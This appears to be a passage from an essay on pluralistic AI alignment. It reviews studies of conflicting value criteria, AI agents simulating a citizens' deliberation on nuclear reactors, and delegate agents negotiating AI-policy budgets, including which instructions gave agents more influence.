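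The same data show how much a company can lose by removing disagreement. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) includes about 15,000 criteria that participants rated or wrote for 986 requests. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary and another was to include the Islamic context. On whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, some people wanted a clear verdict and others a balanced account. The full dataset keeps these conflicts, but a shorter "core" version keeps at most four popular and compatible criteria for each request, and it leaves out the demand for a clear verdict on basic income.

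Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions with 982 people, who ranked new replies to some of the requests. The full criteria matched the crowd's overall ranking on 75% of comparisons and the core criteria on 76%. The overall ranking averages everyone's rankings, so a version that dropped a minority's criteria could still match it well, and the similar results don't show that the core keeps everything important. Individuals preferred the reply with the higher score only a little over 60% of the time.

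The father would probably not have taken part in either exercise. Huang and colleagues screened out people who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because pilot participants without that background had struggled. OpenAI required participants to read English. Both requirements had practical reasons, but they exclude people who may never use a chatbot and can still be affected by its advice.

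### Agents that deliberate for people

Most people don't have time to be consulted about every rule. Simulating them could save that time, but a test against a real public debate went badly. In 2017, South Korea convened a panel of citizens to discuss whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used the panel's first survey to build 498 AI agents and ran the simulation with six different models. Among real participants who took a side, 57% favoured resuming construction at the start and 59% at the end. The agents' starting figure ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After three rounds of debate, most agents in all six simulations wanted to stop construction, whereas the real panel decided to resume it.

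Agents may do better if they first ask people what they think. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this with 746 Americans, who helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each participant tried three methods in random order. In one, an agent interviewed them and then argued for them in a discussion with other agents. In another, they joined such a discussion themselves. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy.

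| Method | Average satisfaction (1–10) |
|---|---|
| Taking part directly | 7.6 |
| An agent taking part for them | 6.9 |
| A single AI model | 6.1 |

People preferred speaking for themselves to having an agent, and preferred an agent to the single model. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure comes from a questionnaire given after each method. On the direct comparison in the table, agents closed 0.8 points of the 1.5-point gap, or about half.

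"Taking part directly" meant debating with four AI agents. Participants split evenly when asked to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans, but none of them had tried the human discussion. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". A person who sends an agent hears less of what might have persuaded her, and participants did change their minds slightly more when they took part themselves. They moved an average of 15.4% of the budget, compared with 13.9% when an agent spoke for them.

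The researchers chose budgets because written policies had hidden the disagreement. In 1,000 earlier discussions, agents representing simulated people drafted rules for groups of AI agents working together. These agents agreed at the first opportunity every time, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the wording. Opinion polls also hide disagreement when they let people endorse every value on a list. A budget makes people choose, because more money for one priority means less for another.

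Budgets also gave Anthis and colleagues a way to measure influence. They compared the budget each person wanted with the one the group adopted:

**similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences, in percentage points**

Suppose someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group splits it equally. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

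In 5,947 discussions among agents acting for simulated people, the researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions. Agents had more influence if they were told to write at length, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating those numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Agents also had more influence when they spoke later. Those running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. Whether an agent used logical argument or personal stories made no clear difference.

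An agent's influence therefore depended partly on factors unrelated to the merits of its case. A person who knew this could tell her agent to be long-winded and stubborn, and a person who could afford a better model might get more of the budget. Some of the difference in influence may be fair, since people with detailed or strong views have more to say. But if everyone gave their agents those instructions, the advantage would disappear and the discussions would become longer and less cooperative. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns to use at any point, but they have not yet tested this.
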